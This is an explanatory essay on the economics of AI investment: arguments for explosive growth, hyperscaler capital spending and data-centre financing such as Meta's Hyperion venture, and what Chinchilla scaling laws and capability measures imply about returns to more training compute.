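# Hyperscale AI investment and the case for explosive economic growth

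## What is the bet on ever-larger AI models?

Technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computers to build and run artificial intelligence. They are doing this partly to meet demand for current products and partly as a bet that bigger computers will keep producing more capable AI, that AI will eventually do most of the work people do, and that the world economy will then grow many times faster than it ever has. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, describe developers as "betting that computing power will remain important". They think progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically.

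The argument for explosive growth developed over about sixty years. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a cleverer successor. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff worked out how growth might look under that kind of self-improvement. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, describe his work in *From AGI to ASI*. In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson added machine intelligence to a growth model. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* gives his result as growth of 45% a year once AI can do every human task. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, judged growth above 30% a year by 2100 plausible but far from certain.

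*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a series of essays, was the fullest early statement to tie all this to an investment forecast, with dates and dollar figures. Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and had by then founded an investment firm focused on advanced AI, so he had a financial stake in the argument. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called the work a useful synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversations but warned that it relied on a lot of speculation.

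### Terms

Compute is the computing power used to build or run AI. Researchers measure the compute used in a training run in FLOP, which are individual arithmetic operations such as multiplications. In the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner uses estimates of about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for training OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training its GPT-4 (2023).

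Training sets a model's internal numbers. It starts with pretraining on a vast body of text, followed by later stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that work. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request or do a task. A lab pays to train each model once, but it pays for inference every time somebody uses the model.

Both run on AI chips, which are processors that do many multiplications at once. Most come from Nvidia. A supercluster is a very large group of these chips, with connections fast enough for all of them to work on one training run. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* estimates that the cluster used to train GPT-4 was equivalent to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, cost $500 million and used 10 megawatts of power (section IIIa, "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster").

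Hyperscalers are the few companies that own very large fleets of data centres, chiefly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (which Alphabet owns), train the most capable models. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on things that last for years, in this case chips, buildings and power equipment.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Definitions vary, and the choice of definition affects any forecast. Aschenbrenner counts a system as AGI if it could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, and he allows that robotics might take longer. AGI in that sense could arrive while people still do all the bricklaying and haircutting. Explosive growth means world output growing by 30% a year or more, about ten times the recent rate.

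### From money to growth and back

The basic argument is that AI investment creates a feedback loop. Money buys compute, which makes models more capable. More capable models automate more work, which raises output, and the extra output funds more compute.

Money buys compute only if there are chips to buy and somewhere to run them. About half the cost of a cluster goes on things like power, buildings and cooling, and Aschenbrenner thought electricity would run short before chips did. He extrapolated that AI would use the equivalent of a fifth of US electricity production in about 2028 and all of it in about 2030. Unless the power industry grows faster than it has for generations, the spending will not produce the expected compute. Lenders could also pull back before power runs short.

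The claim that more compute makes models more capable rests on scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and training compute. These laws are observed regularities that "could someday end", according to the White House chapter. Algorithmic progress also lets a lab reach the same ability with less compute, and researchers multiply that gain by physical compute to get what they call effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows about tenfold a year, rounding down from 11.25, the product of yearly gains of 1.5 times from cheaper hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from algorithms. Aschenbrenner's trend lines give about the same rate.

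Such sums leave out how much more useful a model becomes as effective compute grows. If each further step in ability needs ten times as much compute as the last, repeated tenfold increases produce steady progress but no acceleration. Labs could also run out of training data. Aschenbrenner pointed out that Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), while a standard crawl of the public web held about 30 trillion once researchers had removed the duplicates. He expected labs to find a way round this, but conceded "a very real chance" that progress would stall.

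A model can pass a test without yet being able to do a job. Aschenbrenner expects a "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that a firm could take on like a new employee, able to use a computer, read the company's documents and work alone for weeks. Before that, he expects a period in which firms must change so many routines to use each model that much of its value goes unrealised. Unreliability could prolong this period. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still described leading systems as "jagged", excellent at some hard tasks and poor at some easy ones. Laws that require a human doctor or lawyer would slow automation however good the models became.

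Whether automated work then produces fast growth depends on which tasks remain unautomated, because more of one input helps little while another is scarce. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner acknowledges that machines took over roughly 80% of the work people did in 1800 without causing explosive growth, since everyone moved into the remaining 20% and those tasks limited the pace of growth. He replies that AI need only automate AI research at first, which happens on computers, and that the resulting systems would then solve robotics and the other remaining problems. His case for explosive growth therefore depends largely on AI research speeding up first.

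Finally, the proceeds have to go to whoever buys the chips. This already happens on a small scale, since labs use sales from one cluster to raise money for the next. Aschenbrenner estimates that if a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million subscribers paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, Microsoft would take in about $140 billion a year. But competition could keep the proceeds from reaching chip buyers. Genewein and colleagues cite studies in which the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, which benefits users much more than the owners of last year's chips.

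AI could also speed up growth by doing scientific research. This could raise total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, without AI taking over existing jobs one at a time. Aschenbrenner imagines the technological progress of the twentieth century compressed into less than a decade. AI already produces high-quality research. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and faster algorithms for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). But both results are in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, whereas a new drug has to be tested in laboratories and on patients. The argument is weak if such tests take as long as ever, or if good ideas become harder to find as quickly as the number of researchers grows.

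The full loop works only if all five links hold, so it can be much less likely than any one of them. If each link had an 80% chance and they were independent, the full loop would have about a 33% chance. The links are not really independent, because a model able to automate AI research would strengthen several at once, so the joint chance could be a good deal higher.

### What 30% a year means

Output growing at a yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. The historical rates here are from Davidson.

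| Growth a year | Doubling time | Output after ten years | Where this rate occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 231 years | 1.03 times | World output, around 1400 |
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times | Output per person in the leading economies, over the last 150 years |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times | World output, shortly after 1900 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times | Never, for the world as a whole |

The world economy would become 19 times larger in a century at 3% annual growth, and in about eleven years at 30%. Aschenbrenner reproduces estimates by Hanson in which world output doubled every 58 years in the era that began around 1730, or 1.2% growth a year, and every 15 years in the industrial era that followed from 1903, or 4.7% a year. By these estimates, the growth rate roughly quadrupled between the two eras. Explosive growth would multiply the present rate by ten, and Aschenbrenner thinks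 it might go higher, mentioning "multiple doublings a year". Two doublings in a year is growth of 300%.

Davidson gives weight to two readings of economic history. Output per person in the richest countries has grown steadily at about 2% a year for 150 years, which suggests that it will continue at that rate. But over ten thousand years, world growth has sped up. It took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Davidson would rely on the steady record for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and increasingly on the long record for later decades.

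Most published estimates of AI's economic effect are far smaller. The estimates in the White House chapter range from about 1% to 45% of extra GDP, mostly over ten years, and assume that AI only partly replaces human labour. Even a 45% gain adds less than four percentage points to annual growth when spread over a decade, whereas Hanson's 45% is growth in a single year.

### Three separate bets

People who expect AI to "pay off" may mean any of three things. The investor's bet is that revenue will repay the cost of the chips and buildings before they wear out or go out of date. The technical bet is that scale and better methods together will lead to AGI. The social bet is that AGI will bring explosive economic growth.

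Investors could profit without AGI, since the Office add-on needs only useful software and willing customers. They could also lose money even if AGI is built, because it might come three years after the loans fall due, or several companies might reach it together and compete the profit away. Aschenbrenner himself expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, in which case shareholders' returns would depend on the US government. He cites Britain's railway boom of the 1840s and the telecoms boom of 1996–2001 as precedents for the scale of the spending. Both booms ruined many shareholders but left networks that people used for decades.

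The other two bets can also succeed or fail separately. AGI could arrive and matter only about as much as the internet or the smartphone, a possibility that Genewein and colleagues take seriously. Or someone could build AGI on modest hardware, which would make the giant clusters unnecessary but might still set off explosive growth. Even winning all three bets would not settle whether society should want so much investment so fast.

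Aschenbrenner's own fund shows that money and forecasts can be only loosely connected. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) reports that the fund's assets fell from $45 billion to around $10 billion in July 2026, when chip stocks dropped and lenders demanded cash against positions bought largely with borrowed money. The fund sold its leveraged share portfolio to the trading firm Citadel at a discount. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early August the fund was investing again, with a $400 million bet.

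Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but told investors that it expects "full-on superintelligence in 2028", as Dina (2026) reported in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*. The crash did not wipe out the fund's earlier gains. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, puts its gain for the year to late November at 88.5%. These results do not test whether data centres will earn back their cost, but they show that an investor can be early and right about the technology and still come close to ruin because of timing and debt.

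### How Aschenbrenner's dates have held up

Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast AI spending well in *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that world AI investment would be about $500 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, a figure he admitted seemed outrageous. In November 2026 Stephen Witt wrote in the New Yorker, in a passage Varun quotes, that AI infrastructure spending rivalled the US defence budget.

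Aschenbrenner forecast that the largest single training cluster would need about 1 gigawatt in 2026 and about 10 gigawatts in 2028. The closest example to the 2028 figure in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard of his essay, is Meta's Hyperion site, planned at 7.5 gigawatts. Microsoft has more than 10 gigawatts under contract, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres, but that total is spread over many sites. Aschenbrenner was right that power would become the tightest constraint and that natural gas would fill much of the gap. But his estimate that gas plants could be built in about two years was too optimistic, as lead times for the largest turbines have since reached six years.

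The deadline for Aschenbrenner's forecast of "AGI by 2027" is still a year away, but most of the abilities he expected before then have arrived. When he wrote, the best model scored about 60% on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions on which specialists score about 80%, and he expected models to master the test within a generation or two. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 94.3% by May 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* extrapolates from similar trends to a general "digital worker" only in the early 2030s, or sooner if AI speeds up AI research. Some of the difference between the forecasts comes from their definitions, because a digital worker that can do most virtual jobs is a broader target than Aschenbrenner's, an AI that can do the job of an AI researcher.

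His political forecasts fared worse. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that by May 2026 most had either not come true or been contradicted by events. The labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and Washington had loosened the chip export controls he expected it to tighten. The report also gives him less credit for his successful forecasts, because a reader of the trade press and chipmakers' investor slides could have made most of them.

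This record does not yet test the claim that AI will cause explosive economic growth. Aschenbrenner gave dates for his predictions about computing clusters, power demand and AGI, but said only that the economic explosion would come in the 2030s. His table of growth eras, adapted from Hanson, shows superintelligence becoming the main source of growth in 2030, with four question marks in place of a doubling time.

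## How much is being spent, and whose money is it?

The argument begins with money buying computing power, and five companies supply most of that money. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles the capital expenditure of these five hyperscalers. Its figures up to 2025 come from company filings, and those for 2026 come mostly from forecasts the companies had given by June. Four of the companies have given newer figures since. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) reports those for Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, and Meta's range appears in *美国AI投资热潮下的“内贷危机”* (2026), a Chinese commentary on AI finance by Yicai (第一财经).

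| $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (June forecast) | 2026 (autumn guidance) | 2027 (June estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | about 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | up to 205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | about 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | – | 105 |
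| Total | 155 | about 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | up to 805 | 1,090 |

The autumn total uses the top of each range and keeps Oracle's June figure. By that total, the five companies will spend about twice as much in 2026 as in 2025, and five times as much as in 2022.

The figures in the 2027 column are less certain than the rest because no company has issued formal guidance for that year. Wachter and Wachter estimated them from signed contracts, leases and capacity targets. Microsoft's $250 billion, for example, is based on leases it has signed that have not yet begun. The value of those leases rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026.

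The totals include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and delivery network, office buildings and ordinary cloud computing. Treating 2022 as the normal level of spending leaves about $650 billion of the 2026 total as new. This is a rough estimate, because some of the 2022 money went on AI and the companies' other businesses have grown since. Goldman Sachs starts instead from analysts' forecasts of Nvidia's data-centre sales and works out what buildings and power those chips would need. It gets a broadly similar figure of $765 billion of AI capital expenditure in 2026, rising to $1.6 trillion a year.

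The table also misses some AI spending. Elon Musk's xAI and four smaller companies that rent out AI chips added about $38 billion in 2025, and Oracle's figure excludes chips that its customers supply themselves. Differences in financial years also affect the total a little. Microsoft's year ends in June and Oracle's in May, which probably explains why other counts put the 2025 total above $400 billion.

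By late October 2026 the same five companies had also committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The count covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, plus some unrelated items. Adding this total to the table would count some spending twice, because part of it will appear there as capital expenditure in later years. Such a count also includes all the rent on a 30-year lease, even though it is due over three decades.

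### What a campus costs

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution's September conference, puts the cost of a 200-megawatt training campus at about $8.2 billion. The campus draws twenty times as much power as the cluster Aschenbrenner describes for GPT-4. Computing equipment accounts for $5.6 billion of the cost, or about two thirds. The building costs $2.2 billion, and substations, transmission lines and the grid connection cost another $0.4 billion.

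The power supply determines how many chips the campus can hold. Cooling and other overheads use about 33 of the 200 megawatts, which leaves 167 for the computers. An Nvidia rack, a cabinet of 72 chips that work together, draws about 142 kilowatts, so the campus holds about 1,170 racks, or some 84,000 chips. At roughly $4 million each, the racks cost $4.7 billion, and most of the rest goes on networking and storage. The site uses as much electricity as 170,000 American households.

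At this price, a gigawatt costs $41 billion. The 10-gigawatt cluster that Aschenbrenner expected for 2028 would cost $410 billion, about half of what the five companies will spend in total in 2026.

Meta's 2025 financing for Hyperion, one of the largest sites under construction, almost certainly excludes the chips. It covers about 2 gigawatts for around $30 billion. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, 2 gigawatts would cost $82 billion, made up of $26 billion for buildings and power and $56 billion for computing equipment. The full 7.5 gigawatts now planned for the site would cost about $310 billion at those prices, including chips.

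### Is this bigger than the railways?

Developers abandon many announced campuses, so adding them all up would overstate the American build-out. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reports that in the September draft's central case, developers finish 183 gigawatts by 2032 and 117 gigawatts later, and never finish another 227. Spending in that case still totals $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year.

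Van Nieuwerburgh's earlier draft, from March, put the share at 2.8%. It took 200 gigawatts at $41 billion each, or $8.2 trillion, and spread that over eight years in which GDP grows 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. The September draft adds the money that developers will spend by 2032 on campuses they finish later. It also assumes that the cost per megawatt rises 4% a year from 2025, while the March draft held it flat.

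A slightly lower assumption about GDP growth explains little of the change. Van Nieuwerburgh explained in a Brookings podcast interview, *The $10 trillion question* (2026), that the September share would still be about 3.5% with 5% growth. Even if a productivity boom lifted real growth to 4% a year, the share would fall only to about 3%.

The estimate assumes rising costs even though computing keeps getting cheaper, because it is based on megawatts rather than arithmetic operations. A new rack costs more than an old one but does far more work per watt, so the amount of compute purchased should grow faster than the spending.

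The two drafts also give different figures for past American booms. The September draft's figures for canals, electrification and highways are the ones Van Nieuwerburgh gave in the interview.

| Average investment, % of US GDP a year | March draft | September revision |
|---|---|---|
| Canals | – | 0.66 |
| Railways | 2.4 (1865–1890) | 2.24 (1870–1890) |
| Electrification | 1.1 (1905–1925) | about 0.5 |
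| Highways | 1.6 (1956–1973) | about 1.1 |
| Telecoms and fibre | 0.8 (1996–2003) | 1.10 (1996–2003) |
| AI, projected for 2025–2032 | 2.8 | 3.63 |

The electrification figure halved in six months and the telecoms figure rose by more than a third, so small differences between rows are not reliable. Van Nieuwerburgh conceded in the Brookings interview that the historical series do not all measure the same things. The railway figure, for instance, leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. In some years, railway investment exceeded 4% of GDP.

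The railway figure omits rolling stock, but the AI figure includes its equivalent, computing equipment. This equipment accounts for about two thirds of the spending, and owners will replace it long before the buildings wear out. Buildings and power alone would average about 1.2% of GDP. On that measure, the AI build-out is about the size of the highway or telecoms boom and roughly half the size of the railway boom.

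In *Financing the AI boom*, a January bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (the central banks' bank), Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) called the boom "not particularly large by historical standards". They counted what companies had already spent on American data centres and chip factories, which came to about 1% of GDP by mid-2025. This was similar in size to the shale boom of the mid-2010s and half the rise in IT investment during the dot-com boom. Japan's commercial property boom and Australia's mining boom were more than five times as large relative to GDP.

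Much of the disagreement arises because the bulletin covers spending up to mid-2025, whereas most of the $10.3 trillion is still to come. But the bulletin's projections already look low. Its high scenario had data-centre spending reaching 1.3% of GDP in five years. According to Yicai, Goldman Sachs expected in August that AI-related investment inside the United States would reach $581 billion in 2026, or 1.8% of GDP, though this may cover more than data centres.

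### Where the money comes from when cash runs short

The hyperscalers used to pay for their data centres mostly out of earnings. In the third quarter of 2025, America's largest technology companies for the first time spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations, according to *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's research blog. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five hyperscalers to do the same over the whole of 2026. The investment bank Morgan Stanley, whose projections appear in the March draft, expects outside investors to supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion that the hyperscalers will need for extra computing between 2025 and 2028.

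The simplest way to fill the gap is to sell bonds. A hyperscaler borrows in its own name and owes the money whatever happens to any particular data centre, so lenders charge it low interest. According to Kansas City Fed research cited by Yicai, AI-related companies' share of new investment-grade corporate bonds in the US rose from about 2% in 2023 to about 10% in the first half of 2026. But bonds appear as debt on the company's balance sheet, which can hurt its credit rating and share price.

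Leasing lets hyperscalers use data centres without financing the construction themselves. A developer builds the data centre, the hyperscaler agrees to rent it for years, and the developer borrows against the future rent. Lenders accept the arrangement because the hyperscaler has a strong credit rating. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public rating, so they get much of their computing capacity through the hyperscalers, in effect relying on the hyperscalers' creditworthiness. The rating agency Moody's, cited by Van Nieuwerburgh, found that the hyperscalers had about $970 billion of lease commitments, $660 billion of which did not appear on their balance sheets.

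The developer often sets up a special-purpose company only to own the data centre, collect the rent and repay the debt. If the developer goes bankrupt, this legal separation prevents its other creditors from claiming the data centre. Debt on the buildings and power equipment is often 70 to 80% of their value, far more than a hyperscaler would carry on its own books.

Much of the lending comes from private credit funds, which raise money from institutions, negotiate each loan directly with the borrower and usually hold it until it matures. Aldasoro and colleagues found that such funds had more than $200 billion in outstanding loans to AI-related companies, up from almost nothing. These loans made up nearly 8% of all private credit. The average AI loan was $169 million, compared with $90 million for other loans, but the interest margin was nearly the same (6.2 percentage points compared with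 6.1).

Lenders were therefore treating AI companies as ordinary risks while shareholders paid prices that assumed extraordinary profits. Aldasoro and colleagues infer that either lenders are underestimating the danger or shareholders are overestimating the returns. I think this inference is hasty, because a company can have both an average chance of default and a small chance of enormous profit, which would benefit only its shareholders.

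Chips can also serve as collateral. CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents them out, takes out loans that it draws in stages, each secured by specific customers' contracts. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the company's filings, describes the next loan as about $4.5 billion, backed by chips and a contract with Meta. CoreWeave said the loan would finance more than 90% of the associated spending at a yield of 7 to 7.5%.

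By contrast, some of CoreWeave's existing bonds briefly yielded about 16% in October, according to Yicai. Much of the difference presumably reflects Meta's promise to pay, but Meta owes the money only if CoreWeave delivers the computing power. The chips offer lenders less protection than a leased aircraft would, because they go out of date much sooner.

Suppliers also invest in their customers. In January 2026, Nvidia bought another $2 billion of shares in CoreWeave, one of its main customers. Yicai cites a Bank for International Settlements study of American AI companies from 2021 to 2025, in which 55% of the investment they received came from other companies in the AI supply chain. Of the investment between companies in the chain, 46% was between businesses that already traded with each other. These figures suggest that about a quarter of the investment came from a supplier or a customer.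 Such deals make sales weaker evidence of demand, because the seller has supplied part of the buyer's money. If the buyer fails, the seller loses its investment and its future sales.

In October 2026, several banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced a $63 billion deal that combines most of these methods. A new company will buy AI chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom also gives the senior lenders some protection against a fall in the equipment's resale value.

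### Hyperion: who pays if Meta leaves?

Meta originally owned all of Hyperion, but sold 80% to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft. Their joint venture, Beignet, then borrowed $27 billion in October 2025 against a project worth about $30 billion. The debt was the largest single investment-grade corporate issue in US history. Standard & Poor's rated it A+, one notch below Meta's own rating.

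Debt is 90% of the project's value, compared with 25% on Meta's own books at the end of 2025. Meta owns only a minority of the venture, so it does not have to include the $27 billion in its accounts.

Meta is the only tenant. It has agreed to five consecutive four-year leases, from 2029, when the site should open, to 2049, when the debt matures. At each renewal it can give up some or all of the campus. Few lenders would lend for two decades against a four-year lease, so Meta also gave a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves, the venture offers the property for sale, and Meta pays the difference if the sale price is below an agreed minimum.

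As an invented example, suppose Meta leaves when the agreed minimum is $20 billion and the best offer is $12 billion. Meta pays the missing $8 billion. If the venture still owes $20 billion, the lenders get all their money back and nothing is left for the owners, so Blue Owl loses its stake and Meta loses its 20%. The lenders lose money only if Meta cannot pay or if the minimum is less than the outstanding debt.

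How well that protects the lenders depends on why Meta leaves. If it has found a better site, another company may want Hyperion, and Meta can easily afford the difference. If demand for AI has collapsed, the resale price will be low just when Meta's finances are under strain. Those finances already look less secure than when the venture borrowed. Yicai reports that Standard & Poor's changed its outlook for Meta's credit rating to negative on 30 October 2026 and forecast that the company's free operating cash flow would be negative $71 billion in 2027.

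Meta's balance sheet omits both the future rent and the guarantee. Meta will eventually have to renew the leases or honor the guarantee, but under US accounting rules neither outcome is likely enough on its own to count as a liability. In the Brookings interview, Van Nieuwerburgh called this a "probability vacuum" and said Meta had followed the rules.

The arrangement's debt yields 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on an ordinary bond. Over the life of the debt, the difference adds more than $5 billion in interest, which Meta pays through higher rent. In exchange, Meta's reported debt stays as low as a software company's, and Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the benefit to its share price far outweighs the extra interest.

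Hyperion avoids one of the main weaknesses of the off-balance-sheet vehicles that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Those vehicles used short-term borrowing to fund long-term mortgages and collapsed when lenders stopped renewing the loans, whereas Hyperion's debt runs for as long as its planned leases. But the risk extends beyond Meta and a few specialist funds. In the Brookings interview, Van Nieuwerburgh gave a preliminary count of about $1.4 trillion in debt from structures of this kind, and banks hold roughly half of it.

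## What does ten times more training compute buy?

The scaling laws used to justify larger training runs forecast how well a model predicts text, not what it can do for a user.

### The Chinchilla formula

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 1.92 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 6.8 equally likely tokens.

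Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that loss falls smoothly as models grow. They advised a lab with ten times more compute to make its model 5.5 times larger but to use only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested that advice at DeepMind by training more than 400 models, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

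L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from the limited amount of text. A and B scale these two losses, and the exponents a and b determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Their sum is the reducible loss.

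Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, because each parameter is used in roughly six arithmetic operations per token. On a fixed compute budget, a larger model therefore has to train on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that labs should increase parameters and text at about the same rate, so ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as much of each. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters, and clearly beat it on a wide range of tests.

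The published fit has E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849. The table shows its results for Chinchilla and two larger models.

| | Chinchilla | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (6ND), FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 221 billion | 700 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
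| Loss from limited size | 0.085 | 0.058 | 0.039 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.074 |
| Reducible loss | 0.227 | 0.160 | 0.113 |
| Total loss | 1.921 | 1.854 | 1.806 |

Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30%, but the total loss by only 3.5%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining reducible loss by another 30%, which is a smaller absolute reduction. Halving the reducible loss takes about 88 times the compute. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, a 10-gigawatt campus costs $369 billion more than a 1-gigawatt one. With the same chips, methods and training time, that extra money would buy one 30% cut in the reducible loss.

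The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. The original team confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding the constants for publication made the fit worse. The corrected values (E = 1.8172, a = 0.3478, b = 0.3658) imply that ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 34%, and that halving it takes about 49 times the compute. They also imply that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is the ratio Chinchilla used, whereas the published constants implied about 70.

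Even a formula that fits well is less reliable far outside the range of the models it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's forecasts got worse as the compute gap between those models and the predicted ones widened. Labs also deliberately depart from 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that minimises loss only for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they train smaller models on far more text because a small model costs less to run.

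### Why the same curve supports opposite conclusions

A pessimist can point out that compute has to grow exponentially just to keep the reducible loss falling at a steady percentage rate, and budgets cannot grow exponentially forever.

An optimist can reply that average loss is a poor guide to usefulness. Most tokens in a text are easy to predict, and a good answer to a hard question may depend on getting a few difficult ones right, so a model can improve greatly on those tokens while its average loss barely changes.

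Test scores often show this kind of threshold. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. The research group Epoch AI found that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that level, each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the smaller models would have concluded that more compute didn't raise the score.

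Long jobs have a threshold too. Suppose a model fails 1% of the steps in a job, and a single failure ruins the job. It has an even chance of finishing a job of 69 steps. Cutting its failure rate by 30%, to 0.7%, raises that to 99 steps. For a firm whose jobs take 90 steps, that could turn a tool that fails at most jobs into one that finishes most of them.

### From loss to ability

Single tests give a poor picture of long-run progress because models soon score close to 100% on them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from about 40 tests covering about 200 models. It gives each model a capability score and each test a difficulty score. A model's expected result on a test follows an S-curve in the difference between these scores, so the method can compare models that never took the same test.

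Epoch AI publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, ahead of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They add that scores have risen faster since labs introduced reasoning models in late 2024, and that Fable 5.2 is above even this faster trend.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that implies the index rises about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. By that estimate, Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra corresponds to slightly more than a doubling of compute. Each tenfold increase has added about the same number of points over many orders of magnitude. But a point has no fixed economic value, and there is little data on the training compute of models released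 since 2024.

Another measure is the length of task a model can finish. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, times how long human experts take on a set of mostly software tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Cotra had forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, but by March thought that was much too low.

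The 12-hour figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because the test had too few tasks long enough to challenge the model. As of January, METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers much longer and more open-ended tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same idea to a different set of machine-learning problems and finds a similar trend, with time horizons rising from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Opus 4.6.

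METR's time horizons doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time during 2025 at around 135 days. If effective compute grew about tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, each tenfold increase coincided with tasks becoming 3.6 to 6.5 times longer. In the invented 69-step job, cutting failures by 30% lengthened the job by only 43%. Better text prediction alone therefore probably does not explain the rise in time horizons. Labs have also changed how they train and run models.

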